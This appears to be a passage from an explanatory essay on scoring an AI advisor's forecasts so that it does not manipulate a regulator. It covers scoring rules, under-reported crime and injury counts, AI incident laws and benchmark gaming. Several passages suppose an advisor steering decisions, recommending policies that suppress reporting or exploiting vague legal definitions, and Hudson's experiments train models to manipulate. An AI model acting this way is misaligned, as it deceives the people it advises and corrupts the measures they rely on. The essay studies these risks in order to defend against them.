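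Othman and Sandholm's result assumes that the principal always takes the option that looks best. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) drops that assumption. Its principal chooses at random, with every option having some chance of being chosen, and divides the score by the probability that the chosen option had. If that probability was 0.01, the principal multiplies the score by 100.

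Each option's score is divided by its probability of being chosen, so that probability cancels out of the advisor's expected total. The advisor expects the same total as if the principal had tried every option once. In the two-option example, an honest advisor expects −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever option the principal favours. An advisor who reports 0.2 for the better option expects −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.478. The lie, which gained the advisor 0.131 without the division, now lowers the expected total by 0.223.

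Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and giving more weight to those less likely to be graded. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines a similar problem in checking AI models' explanations of their own answers. A model estimates how often changing some factor would change its answer, and a verifier tests the estimate by making the changes. The paper shows that a proper score rewards honesty when the verifier fixes the chance of each check in advance, but not necessarily when the checks depend on what the model reported.

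A principal that randomises must sometimes take an option it believes to be bad. To keep forecasts about option E honest, the regulator would have to be willing to abolish reporting now and then. It could make the chance of doing so tiny, but Hudson notes that people often can't commit to sufficiently bad actions, and that training a model with tiny chances takes enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind must give every option some chance of being chosen if the advisor's expected score is to be independent of the choice.

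A simpler idea is to score the advisor on how much it improves on an earlier forecast for the same option. The advisor would then earn nothing for recommending that reporting be abolished, since the earlier forecast for that option would also be zero. But this rule rewards the advisor for getting the principal to take the option that the earlier forecast was most wrong about.

In Chen and colleagues' example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and the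 expert expects to gain 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Two advisors in competition

Hudson replaces the earlier forecast with a rival's. Two or more advisors each forecast the result of every option, and each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always sum to zero. The principal takes the option that received the most favourable forecast from any advisor.

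Hudson proves that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no advisor can gain by changing its report if the others keep theirs the same. Hudson also proves that the principal takes its best option in every equilibrium. An advisor no longer gains by steering the principal towards a predictable option, because doing so raises its rival's accuracy as much as its own. For example, if both advisors forecast zero reports under option E, both score zero.

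In the two-option example, suppose one advisor lies and reports 0.2 for the better option, while the other honestly reports 0.5. The principal relies on the 0.5 report and still takes the better option. The liar's accuracy is −0.916 and its rival's is −0.693, so the liar scores −0.223 and the rival scores 0.223.

The incentive has to be designed deliberately. Hudson proves that, among symmetric rules, only those with this zero-sum form can make honest forecasts optimal when a principal wants to take its best option, whatever its preferences. Two advisors that each receive an ordinary accuracy score would still both benefit from predictable policies.

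Hudson also tried the scheme on small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. During training, the models could learn from the effect of their forecasts on the principal's choice, so they could learn to manipulate it. Models with an ordinary accuracy objective became most accurate about the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off early. With the zero-sum objective, both kinds of accuracy improved and the principal did better.

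In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other eliminated the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive for it. This is encouraging, but the setting is far simpler than a policy decision, and Hudson built the incentive to manipulate directly into the training.

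The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that all the advisors know the same things. An advisor that knows more than its rival about one option gains if the principal takes that option, much like the expert who wanted to correct the solar forecast. Two copies of one model mostly share their knowledge, so the assumption is more reasonable for them than for advisors from competing companies. In Hudson's experiments, advisors with slightly different forecasts did not become dishonest, but the test was mild because the differences were small.

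The principal also has to describe its options in detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about each restaurant without saying what they would order. The forecaster can make the diner more likely to order a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Similarly, the option "Make companies test their systems" lets the advisor's forecast influence which tests the regulator demands. Describing options in more detail creates many more of them, although Hudson shows that the principal can search them by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

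### Advisors with a stake in the decision

The schemes so far assume that the advisor cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert that also benefits from a particular decision. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so would like the mayor to expect rain.

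Boutilier's *compensation rule* takes a proper score and subtracts whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. If a ceremony in the hall is worth three points to the forecaster, the mayor deducts three points from the forecaster's score after choosing the hall. The deduction cancels the gain, which leaves only the incentive to forecast well. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form.

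The mayor therefore needs to know what the decision is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor can only place each of these benefits within a range of width δ, the forecaster may gain up to 2δ by misreporting. If the mayor uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ. To guarantee that the forecaster never prefers to stay silent, the mayor may also have to offer as much as the difference between what the best and worst decisions for the forecaster are worth to it.

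An AI advisor has no relatives who would profit from the decision, but training on one indicator could leave it with a tendency to favour certain policies however it is scored later. The regulator would have to measure that tendency before subtracting it. Boutilier also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. A decision about a ceremony doesn't affect the weather, but a policy does affect the number of incidents, so a compensation rule would have to be combined with one of the other schemes.

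A forecaster may also act to change the outcome it is forecasting. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) note that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. They describe all the proper scoring rules that are *principal-aligned*, which never reward an action that harms the principal.

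With n forecasters, the worst-case cost of such rules is on the order of n times that of a rule without this protection. This makes sense, since any of the forecasters might be in a position to do harm. The cost may matter less for AI advisors, because points cost nothing to award, unless the developer also uses the points to decide which model to keep.

### Scoring advice against something it can't change

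*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) starts from the idea that advice should influence the decision but not the fact about the world that the principal uses to score the advice. If y is that fact and v(a, y) is the value of taking action a when y holds, an advisor that recommends a earns v(a, y), whether or not the principal follows the recommendation. An advisor that cares only about its score then does best by recommending the action with the highest expected value.

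The regulator could commission a confidential survey of incidents before it asks for advice, and hide the results from the advisor. It would then score each recommendation by how much good the policy does in the situation the survey found. It couldn't use next quarter's incident count for scoring, because the recommendation can change that count. Della Penna says the guarantee fails when the principal always follows the advice and sees only the result of the action it took, as the regulator normally does.

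This proposal deals well with option B, since new paperwork can't change a survey from last month. But to write down v(a, y), the regulator has to know what testing, paperwork and confidential reporting would each achieve in every situation the survey might find, which is most of what it wanted advice about. The score is more useful when the situation is hard to determine but everyone agrees what to do once they know it.

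The advisor must also have no influence over how anyone establishes the fact. Della Penna shows that if this condition partly fails, honest advice loses at most 2Lε of its lead over dishonest advice, where L is the range of possible scores and ε is the most that the advice can shift the evaluation's probabilities. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the probabilities can shift by 5 percentage points, honest advice must start with an expected lead of more than 0.1 to be sure of keeping the higher expected score.

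Larger rewards don't help with this, because they increase the lead and the loss in the same proportion. They can, however, outweigh an advisor's own stake in the decision, as long as that stake has a limit. Using one AI model to make the decision and another to judge it isn't enough either, because the advisor can still influence its own score if the judge reads a summary that the advisor wrote.

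### What honest forecasts of the count leave out

Suppose that one of these schemes works perfectly. The regulator asks what the count will be under options A, B and C and receives honest answers. Option B has the lowest count, so the regulator chooses it. Under Hudson's theorem, this would count as a success, because the regulator got the option it prefers based on the results it asked about.

The regulator therefore also has to ask for forecasts of the reported share r and of true incidents Y. It can then divide each honest count by the honest share to get the number of true incidents, and see that option C is best.

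Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem means that the regulator can't simply add a bonus for accurate forecasts of r to a share rule. The bonus would favour policies that make r easy to predict, and r is easiest to predict when nobody can report anything. The regulator would need competing advisors or random choice for these forecasts too. It would also need to measure r, for example by sending auditors to search a sample of companies' records for incidents and check how many the companies reported.

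Measuring r also makes it harder to misstate Y, because the three forecasts have to satisfy M = rY. Suppose an advisor wants the regulator to choose option B and claims that it will reduce true incidents to 150. If the advisor honestly forecasts 61.5 reported incidents, it must also claim that companies will report 41% of incidents, when the real share will be 30%. If the regulator adopts option B and its auditors find 100 incidents, companies should have reported about 30 of them, compared with the 41 that the advisor's forecast implies. That gap would probably be too large to attribute to chance. But the check covers only incidents that auditors can already find. For harm four years ahead, the regulator would have to wait or score today's forecast against a later one.

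## Advice that reduces reporting instead of incidents

The share of incidents that people report can fall without anyone tampering with a record. Advice that reduces reporting can lower the incident count without preventing harm, and it may have a justification that a sensible official could accept.

| Recommendation | Justification | How it lowers the count |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of an incident | Staff can concentrate on real harm | Borderline cases no longer count |
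| Raise the severity threshold | Trivial reports bury important ones | Minor harm no longer counts |
| Ask for more detail in each report | Investigators need facts to find causes | Busy people file fewer reports |
| Discipline people whose reports reveal a mistake | Carelessness should have consequences | Reporting becomes an admission of guilt |
| Pay a bonus for a clean record | Staff gain a reason to work safely | A report costs somebody the bonus |

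Some of these policies may also prevent incidents, since a worker with a bonus at stake may take more care. Institutions already use similar policies, so an advisor wouldn't have to invent them. Their results are evidence of how people respond to incentives, but not of what AI systems would recommend.

### Crimes that the police didn't record

HMIC, the official police inspectorate, inspected all 43 police forces in England and Wales for *Crime Recording* (2014). Inspectors took a nationally representative sample of 6,880 reported crimes and found that the police had recorded 81% of them. The other 19% amounted to more than 800,000 crimes a year, and the unrecorded share was larger for sexual offences (26%) and violence (33%).

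Police could also remove a crime from the count by deciding later that no crime had taken place. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and found 664 wrong, including more than 200 about rapes. The police correctly classified 96% of the crimes they kept on record. So the count was too low mainly because crimes were missing, not because officers had labelled serious crimes as minor ones.

It is less clear how much of this under-recording came from pressure to meet targets. A few months earlier, a parliamentary committee had concluded that targets distorted recording, and called the evidence incontrovertible. HMIC looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and found relatively little. It mainly blamed weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules, although several forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. The government had abolished its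 national crime-reduction targets in 2010, so the inspection came too late to measure the effect of targets at their height. The 19% therefore shows that a fifth of a count can go missing without anyone planning it, but it is not an estimate of gaming.

Some crimes went unrecorded because certain police forces investigated before recording, and because the rules gave officers up to 72 hours to record a crime. HMIC wanted both practices to end, although checking the facts first sounds prudent.

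Fixing the under-recording would have made the police look worse. If forces had recorded every crime that people reported, recorded crime would have risen by 23% (1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23) and recorded violence by 49%, with no change in crime itself. An advisor scored on recorded crime would therefore score much worse if it recommended complete recording.

### Bonuses for a clean record

Many employers reward workers for reporting few injuries. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated from a survey that 22% of American manufacturers had such schemes in 2010. It also estimated that 69% disciplined workers for unsafe behaviour and 56% tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, accepted that injury-rate bonuses "might be well-intentioned efforts", according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety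 Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). But OSHA preferred rewards for identifying hazards or helping to investigate accidents.

There is little research on whether bonuses suppress reports. GAO reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety and found only two that tested whether incentive schemes affect reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of the two looked at bonuses for low injury rates, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often their colleagues reported injuries. Three other studies found that injuries fell under incentive schemes, but they didn't measure how much of the fall came from workers not reporting injuries.

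Several experts GAO interviewed thought that these bonuses could discourage reporting, especially if an injury is easy to hide or if one report makes a whole team lose its reward. The only study of drug testing after incidents found evidence that it discourages reports of minor injuries that are easy to hide. So it is plausible that bonuses suppress reports, but nobody had shown that they do. GAO explained that this is hard to show because researchers can't see workers' medical records, so they can't identify the people who were hurt and didn't report it.

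Pressure to lower the reported injury rate can also come from customers and regulators. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38% of those whose customers asked for their injury rates had injury-rate bonuses, compared with 13% of the others. A manufacturer that may lose a contract over its injury rate has a reason to want a low one, though these figures don't prove that the requests led to the bonuses. OSHA also uses reported injuries to choose which workplaces to inspect, so a workplace that reports fewer injuries can expect fewer inspections.

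### A falling injury rate at Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 in March 2005. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury rates. After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one worker, while process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had significantly improved personal safety, and it took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. According to the panel, this gave BP "a false sense of confidence".

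Even if every injury had been reported, the count would have been a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because preventing falls does nothing to fix a faulty relief valve. Baker and colleagues also thought that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses, which would have been more informative than injury counts. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, so its report can't show that better indicators would have prevented it.

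A count of AI incidents could mislead a regulator. If most reports concern wrong answers from chatbots, better chatbots will lower the total even while the risk of a major cyberattack grows. An advisor scored on the total would score highest by recommending work on incidents that are common and easy to prevent.

### When more reports are a good sign

Safety can also improve while the number of reports rises, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that safety is declining. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to it can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The number of reports has grown many times over, while fatal airline accidents have become rarer. Aircraft, training and traffic also changed, so this doesn't show how much the reports helped.

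In the 1990s, the researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital units and found more detected drug errors in those whose nurses rated leadership and teamwork more highly. She attributed this to staff in those units being more willing to discuss mistakes. The study covered only eight units, but GAO found a similar pattern elsewhere. Three of four studies on how safety culture affects the reporting of workplace injuries or accidents found that a good culture makes reporting more likely.

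A regulator therefore can't tell from a rise in reports whether things are getting better or worse. Rewarding the advisor for more reports wouldn't solve this, since it could then advise companies to report every trivial fault.

### Telling a safer system from a quieter one

One way to avoid this problem is to ask the people who may have been harmed. The Crime Survey for England and Wales covers crimes that members of the public have experienced, including those they never reported, so a police force can't improve the results by recording fewer crimes. National crime data, including this survey, showed large falls in crime over the 20 years before HMIC's inspection, while the recording rules became stricter. The fall was therefore probably real, even though the police were failing to record a fifth of reported crimes.

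Surveys would work less well for AI. Someone refused a loan because of a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved, and a survey of ordinary users is unlikely to find rare disasters.

A regulator can also compare reports with other records. OSHA checked employers' injury logs against medical records and interviewed workers, aiming to cover about 350 workplaces. But it didn't choose a representative sample, so it couldn't estimate a national reporting rate from the results. HMIC could estimate a national recording rate from its sample, but only for crimes that people had reported to the police.

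The ratio of minor to severe incidents is an easier check, because minor incidents are usually easier to hide. Suppose reports of minor incidents fall from 90 to 45 while reports of severe ones stay at 10. If the system had become safer overall, both should have fallen, so the regulator has reason to suspect that people are reporting a smaller share of minor incidents. This isn't proof, because minor incidents can become rarer without severe ones doing so, as injuries did at BP. The number of severe incidents is also small enough for chance to matter, since a count that averages 10 commonly varies by about three in either direction.

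### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works with two reporting channels.

Suppose companies report 100 incidents to a regulator, a separate public hotline receives reports of 80, and 40 incidents appear in both. Companies reported half of the incidents that the hotline knows about. If they also reported half of all the others, their 100 reports are half of the total, so there were about 200 incidents:

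N ≈ (100 × 80) / 40 = 200

Together, the two channels received 140 different incidents (100 + 80 − 40), so about 60 reached neither. If the method's assumptions hold, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is roughly 33 incidents either way.

The main assumption is independence, meaning that an incident's chance of reaching one channel doesn't depend on whether it reached the other. This is often false, because serious incidents are more likely to reach both. The same reports could come from a very different total:

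| Incidents | True number | Company reports | Hotline reports | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Minor | 300 | 60 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 350 | 100 | 80 | 40 |

The formula still gives 200 for the bottom row, although there were 350 incidents. If the regulator applies it to severe and minor incidents separately, it gets the right answers, 50 and 300. This helps only if the regulator knows which differences between incidents matter.

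Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If employees call the hotline mainly when their company has stayed silent, fewer incidents will appear in both channels, and an overlap of 20 instead of 40 would raise the estimate to 400. Both channels must also cover the same period and use the same definition, and somebody has to recognise when two reports describe the same incident.

When these conditions hold, capture–recapture is good at exposing suppression. If the regulator adopted option B, with its narrower definition and extra paperwork, company reports would fall from 100 to about 62. But if the hotline kept the old definition and still received 40% of incidents, the average overlap between the two sources would fall to about 25, and the estimate would stay close to the true total of 205.

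An advisor scored on this estimate could still give harmful advice. For example, it could suggest that the hotline forward every report to the company concerned, which would then file it with the regulator. This would help companies fix problems sooner. But all 80 hotline incidents would then appear in both channels, company reports would rise to 140, and the estimate would drop to 140 × 80 / 80 = 140, which would omit the 60 incidents that reached neither channel.

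### AI incident rules in December 2026

The European Union and California both require some AI companies to report incidents. The EU has separate rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in regulated products or sensitive decisions, and for general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable ones. California's law, SB 53, covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

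| | EU high-risk systems | EU models with systemic risk | California frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers | Providers | Developers |
| To whom | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services |
| What | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days | 15 days |
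| Position now | Largely waiting for rules that start in 2027 and 2028 | In force | In force |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires incident reporting for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. But earlier this year an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that classify them, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect until those dates.

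The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists reporting deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

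The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident gives advisors considerable room to reduce the number of incidents a company reports. It covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms, including death, serious harm to health and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. An advisor could tell a company, with some plausibility, that an outage is reversible if engineers restored the service within a week, or that a model's contribution to an injury was too remote to count even as indirect.

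Specialists are already unsure whether the EU AI Act requires companies to report some real incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not require one for future incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a case where OpenAI reported despite the doubt. An AI advisor scored on how few reports a company files would have a reason to recommend not reporting in such cases.

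The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a *safety component*, a part of a product that can make an AI system count as high-risk. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the old definition was unclear and risked covering too many systems. Under the new one, a system has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by its provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for convenience or better performance don't qualify on that ground. An advisor could therefore suggest that a company describe a borderline product as a performance tool. The new definition limits this tactic because it also covers components whose failure endangers people or property.

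California's definition of a *critical safety incident* is narrower. It includes loss of control of a frontier model only if this causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or damage property worth over $1 billion. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

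These conditions give a company's advisor several defensible ways to keep an event out of the count. It could say that the deception happened during a test, or that the extra risk wasn't material. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a model caused together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". Since the 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, an advisor could also recommend a legal review before anyone calls an event an incident, as the police forces did when they investigated first and recorded later.

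Other parts of SB 53 encourage reporting. The National Law Review lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation, protection for employees who report safety risks, and a requirement that large developers maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel. Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

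California has the beginnings of a capture–recapture system, because its Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' reports and may also review reports from the public, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. The EU's arrangement is less useful for this purpose. When the AI Office receives a report about a high-risk system, it must pass the information to a national authority, so finding the same incident in both places doesn't help estimate how many incidents went unreported.

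Even in California, incidents that meet the legal definition should be rare. If developers reported four incidents, the public reported three and one appeared in both sets, the formula would give a total of 12, but a second match would halve that to six. To get a useful estimate, the state would also need to collect reports of near misses and less serious incidents, the reports that a higher threshold would eliminate.

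## Advice that targets the benchmark or the easiest milestone

An indicator can also mislead when nobody has falsified the records. A benchmark score can be correct, or a law can have passed, while the intended outcome has hardly improved.

Suppose the regulator scores its advisor by how often companies' AI models refuse the 500 dangerous requests in a published safety benchmark. The advisor recommends that companies train their models on similar requests. Refusals rise from 80% to 99%, and anyone who repeats the test gets 99% too. But people who want to misuse a model can make requests that aren't in the benchmark, and refusals of those may have risen only to 82%. Searching companies' files for unreported incidents wouldn't reveal this problem, because nobody has hidden anything.

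### How preparation narrows to what is tested

A test covers a sample of a larger subject. Imagine a maths course that teaches 100 skills, with an exam that covers 20 of them. If students have mastered half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones, they score 50%, which matches their mastery of the whole course. The teacher then moves lesson time towards the 20 tested skills. Students now master 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Their score rises to 80%, while their mastery of the course falls to 48% (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40%).

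A teacher can teach to the test only if they know which skills it will cover, which is why the economist Edward Lazear compared announced tests with random ones. Giving the students a different test of the same subject can show whether the teacher has done this.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. The district had switched from one commercial test, "Test C", to another, "Test B", after 1986. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade students in 36 schools. Scores are in school years and months, so 3.7 is the level of an average student in the seventh month of third grade.

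| Year | Test | Who gave it | Median school's maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | District | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | District | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | District | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | Researchers | 3.83 |

Scores on the district's own tests fell when it introduced a new test and recovered within three years. The fall was partly due to an unfamiliar test and tougher national norms. But on the old test, the median school was still about four months behind where it had been in 1986. When the researchers scored both 1990 tests against norms of similar age, the gap between them was about six months. Five of the 36 schools did at least a year worse on the old test than on the new one.

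Low effort on a test that didn't count probably wasn't the cause of the lower scores. Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions, and those students scored within a month of their results on the district's test. They hadn't just memorised the questions either, because what they had learned helped with new questions in the style of Test B. It helped much less with other tests of the same subject. On a test that covered the same content as Test B in different formats, students did seven months worse in maths, even after the researchers adjusted for the harder formats. A district that replaced its questions every year but kept their style would therefore have missed most of the problem.

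The results for reading were less consistent. In one comparison, the median school did about equally well on both tests. The findings were also preliminary and came from one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the district and the tests are unidentified. This is a fair complaint, because outsiders can't check the result. The researchers had promised confidentiality to get schools to take part, and another district still withdrew weeks before testing because it feared political trouble.

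Data from Texas test the same idea on a much larger scale. In the 1990s the state judged schools, teachers and principals partly by its own exam, and scores rose sharply. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texan results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools. It expressed the gains in standard deviations so that the two tests could be compared. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state exam, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one.

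The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On the national test, the gap in fourth-grade reading between white and black students in Texas was one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly. On the state exam, the gap was about half as large and had shrunk a lot. A state official who relied on the state exam would have concluded that the policy was helping black students most, even though they may have been benefiting less than anyone else.

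Klein and colleagues didn't establish why the results differed. They thought narrow preparation was a plausible cause, since Texas published its questions after each exam and the next year's were much the same. An earlier study from the same research institute, RAND, had praised Texas's results on the national test, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two studies as in direct conflict. That dispute is about how well Texas did on the national test and doesn't explain why the state exam showed so much more progress. At least some of the gains were real, because fourth-graders in Texas improved more in maths on the national test than students across the country did.

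A smaller study gives more reason to doubt that the state exam is a good way to rank schools. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.88. But schools' average scores on the state maths exam had a correlation of only 0.02 with their averages on another maths test. The schools all came from one part of Texas and can't represent the state, but a parent choosing among them would have learned almost nothing from the official scores.

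### Teachers who changed the answers

Pressure to raise a score can also lead people to falsify it, which is measurement tampering. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for signs that teachers or administrators in Chicago had tampered with exams between 1993 and 2000. The signs were class scores that jumped one year and stalled the next, and suspiciously similar answers among students, such as the same run of correct answers to hard questions. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

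Cheating increased when scores began to matter more. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back students who scored below a minimum. On any one subject's test, about 1.1% of classrooms met Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition of cheating. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, probation raised that rate by 0.43 percentage points, and the rule on holding students back raised it by about 0.65. Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Most of their students were in no danger of missing the cut-offs, so their teachers had little to gain from cheating.

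In 2002 Chicago let the two economists retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision. The classrooms they most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading on the original exam, twice the city's average. On the retest a few weeks later, they lost 16.2 of those points. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept all of their reading gains and most of their maths gains.

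A supervised retest works well against altered answers, but results from Koretz and colleagues suggest it would do little to expose narrow teaching, because the students they studied did just as well on a second test of the same design. Finding out whether students have learned the subject requires a different kind of test.

An AI advisor could recommend a policy that makes tampering easier, such as letting teachers supervise their own students' exams. This would save money and spare children a stranger in the room, but teachers in Chicago who gave the exam to their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat. This is evidence about people's incentives and doesn't show how AI systems behave.

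### Benchmarks for AI systems

AI developers work under similar pressure. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Users can ask anything, which should make the leaderboard harder to prepare for than a fixed exam. But Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

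This raises the published score even if none of the versions is better than the others, because picking the highest score selects partly for luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. (Their simulation is less useful, because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another.)

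Developers can also prepare for the leaderboard's prompts, because some of them repeat. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the leaderboard. They compared the copies with a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the leaderboard, and tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects.

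| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly, much as in the school district. This comparison is weaker than the one between two maths tests, however, because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't measure how helpful an answer is. The model may have become better at conversation without improving its MMLU score. Another AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so some of the gain may come from matching that judge's preferences. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclosed this.

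SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, failed in a different way. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a real fault and must repair the code, and a program then runs tests to check the repair. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, now carries the label "Flawed".

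OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name therefore fails, but a model that saw the original fix during training may know the name and pass. All the models that OpenAI checked, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of at least some tasks or their solutions.

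On those tasks, the benchmark rewards models more for having seen the answer than for being able to work it out. This can happen without any developer cheating, because the projects' code is public and developers train their models on huge amounts of public code. An advisor scored on a company's benchmark results could make the problem worse with respectable advice, such as collecting more code and discussion from well-known Python projects.

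Code can also pass the tests without being something people want to use. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 repairs written by AI. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the human repairs that their projects had adopted. Some rejected AI repairs were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

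METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the models could do, since the models had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest one in the study came out in 2025. Models have become much better at programming since then. But nobody could have told from the benchmark score alone how much of any rise came from better programming.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Most of the faults made tests reject good work. Tests that check too little are more worrying for gaming, because they let an incomplete repair pass. Human reviewers picked this as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI's AI-assisted review found.

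### Which auditing technique works best?

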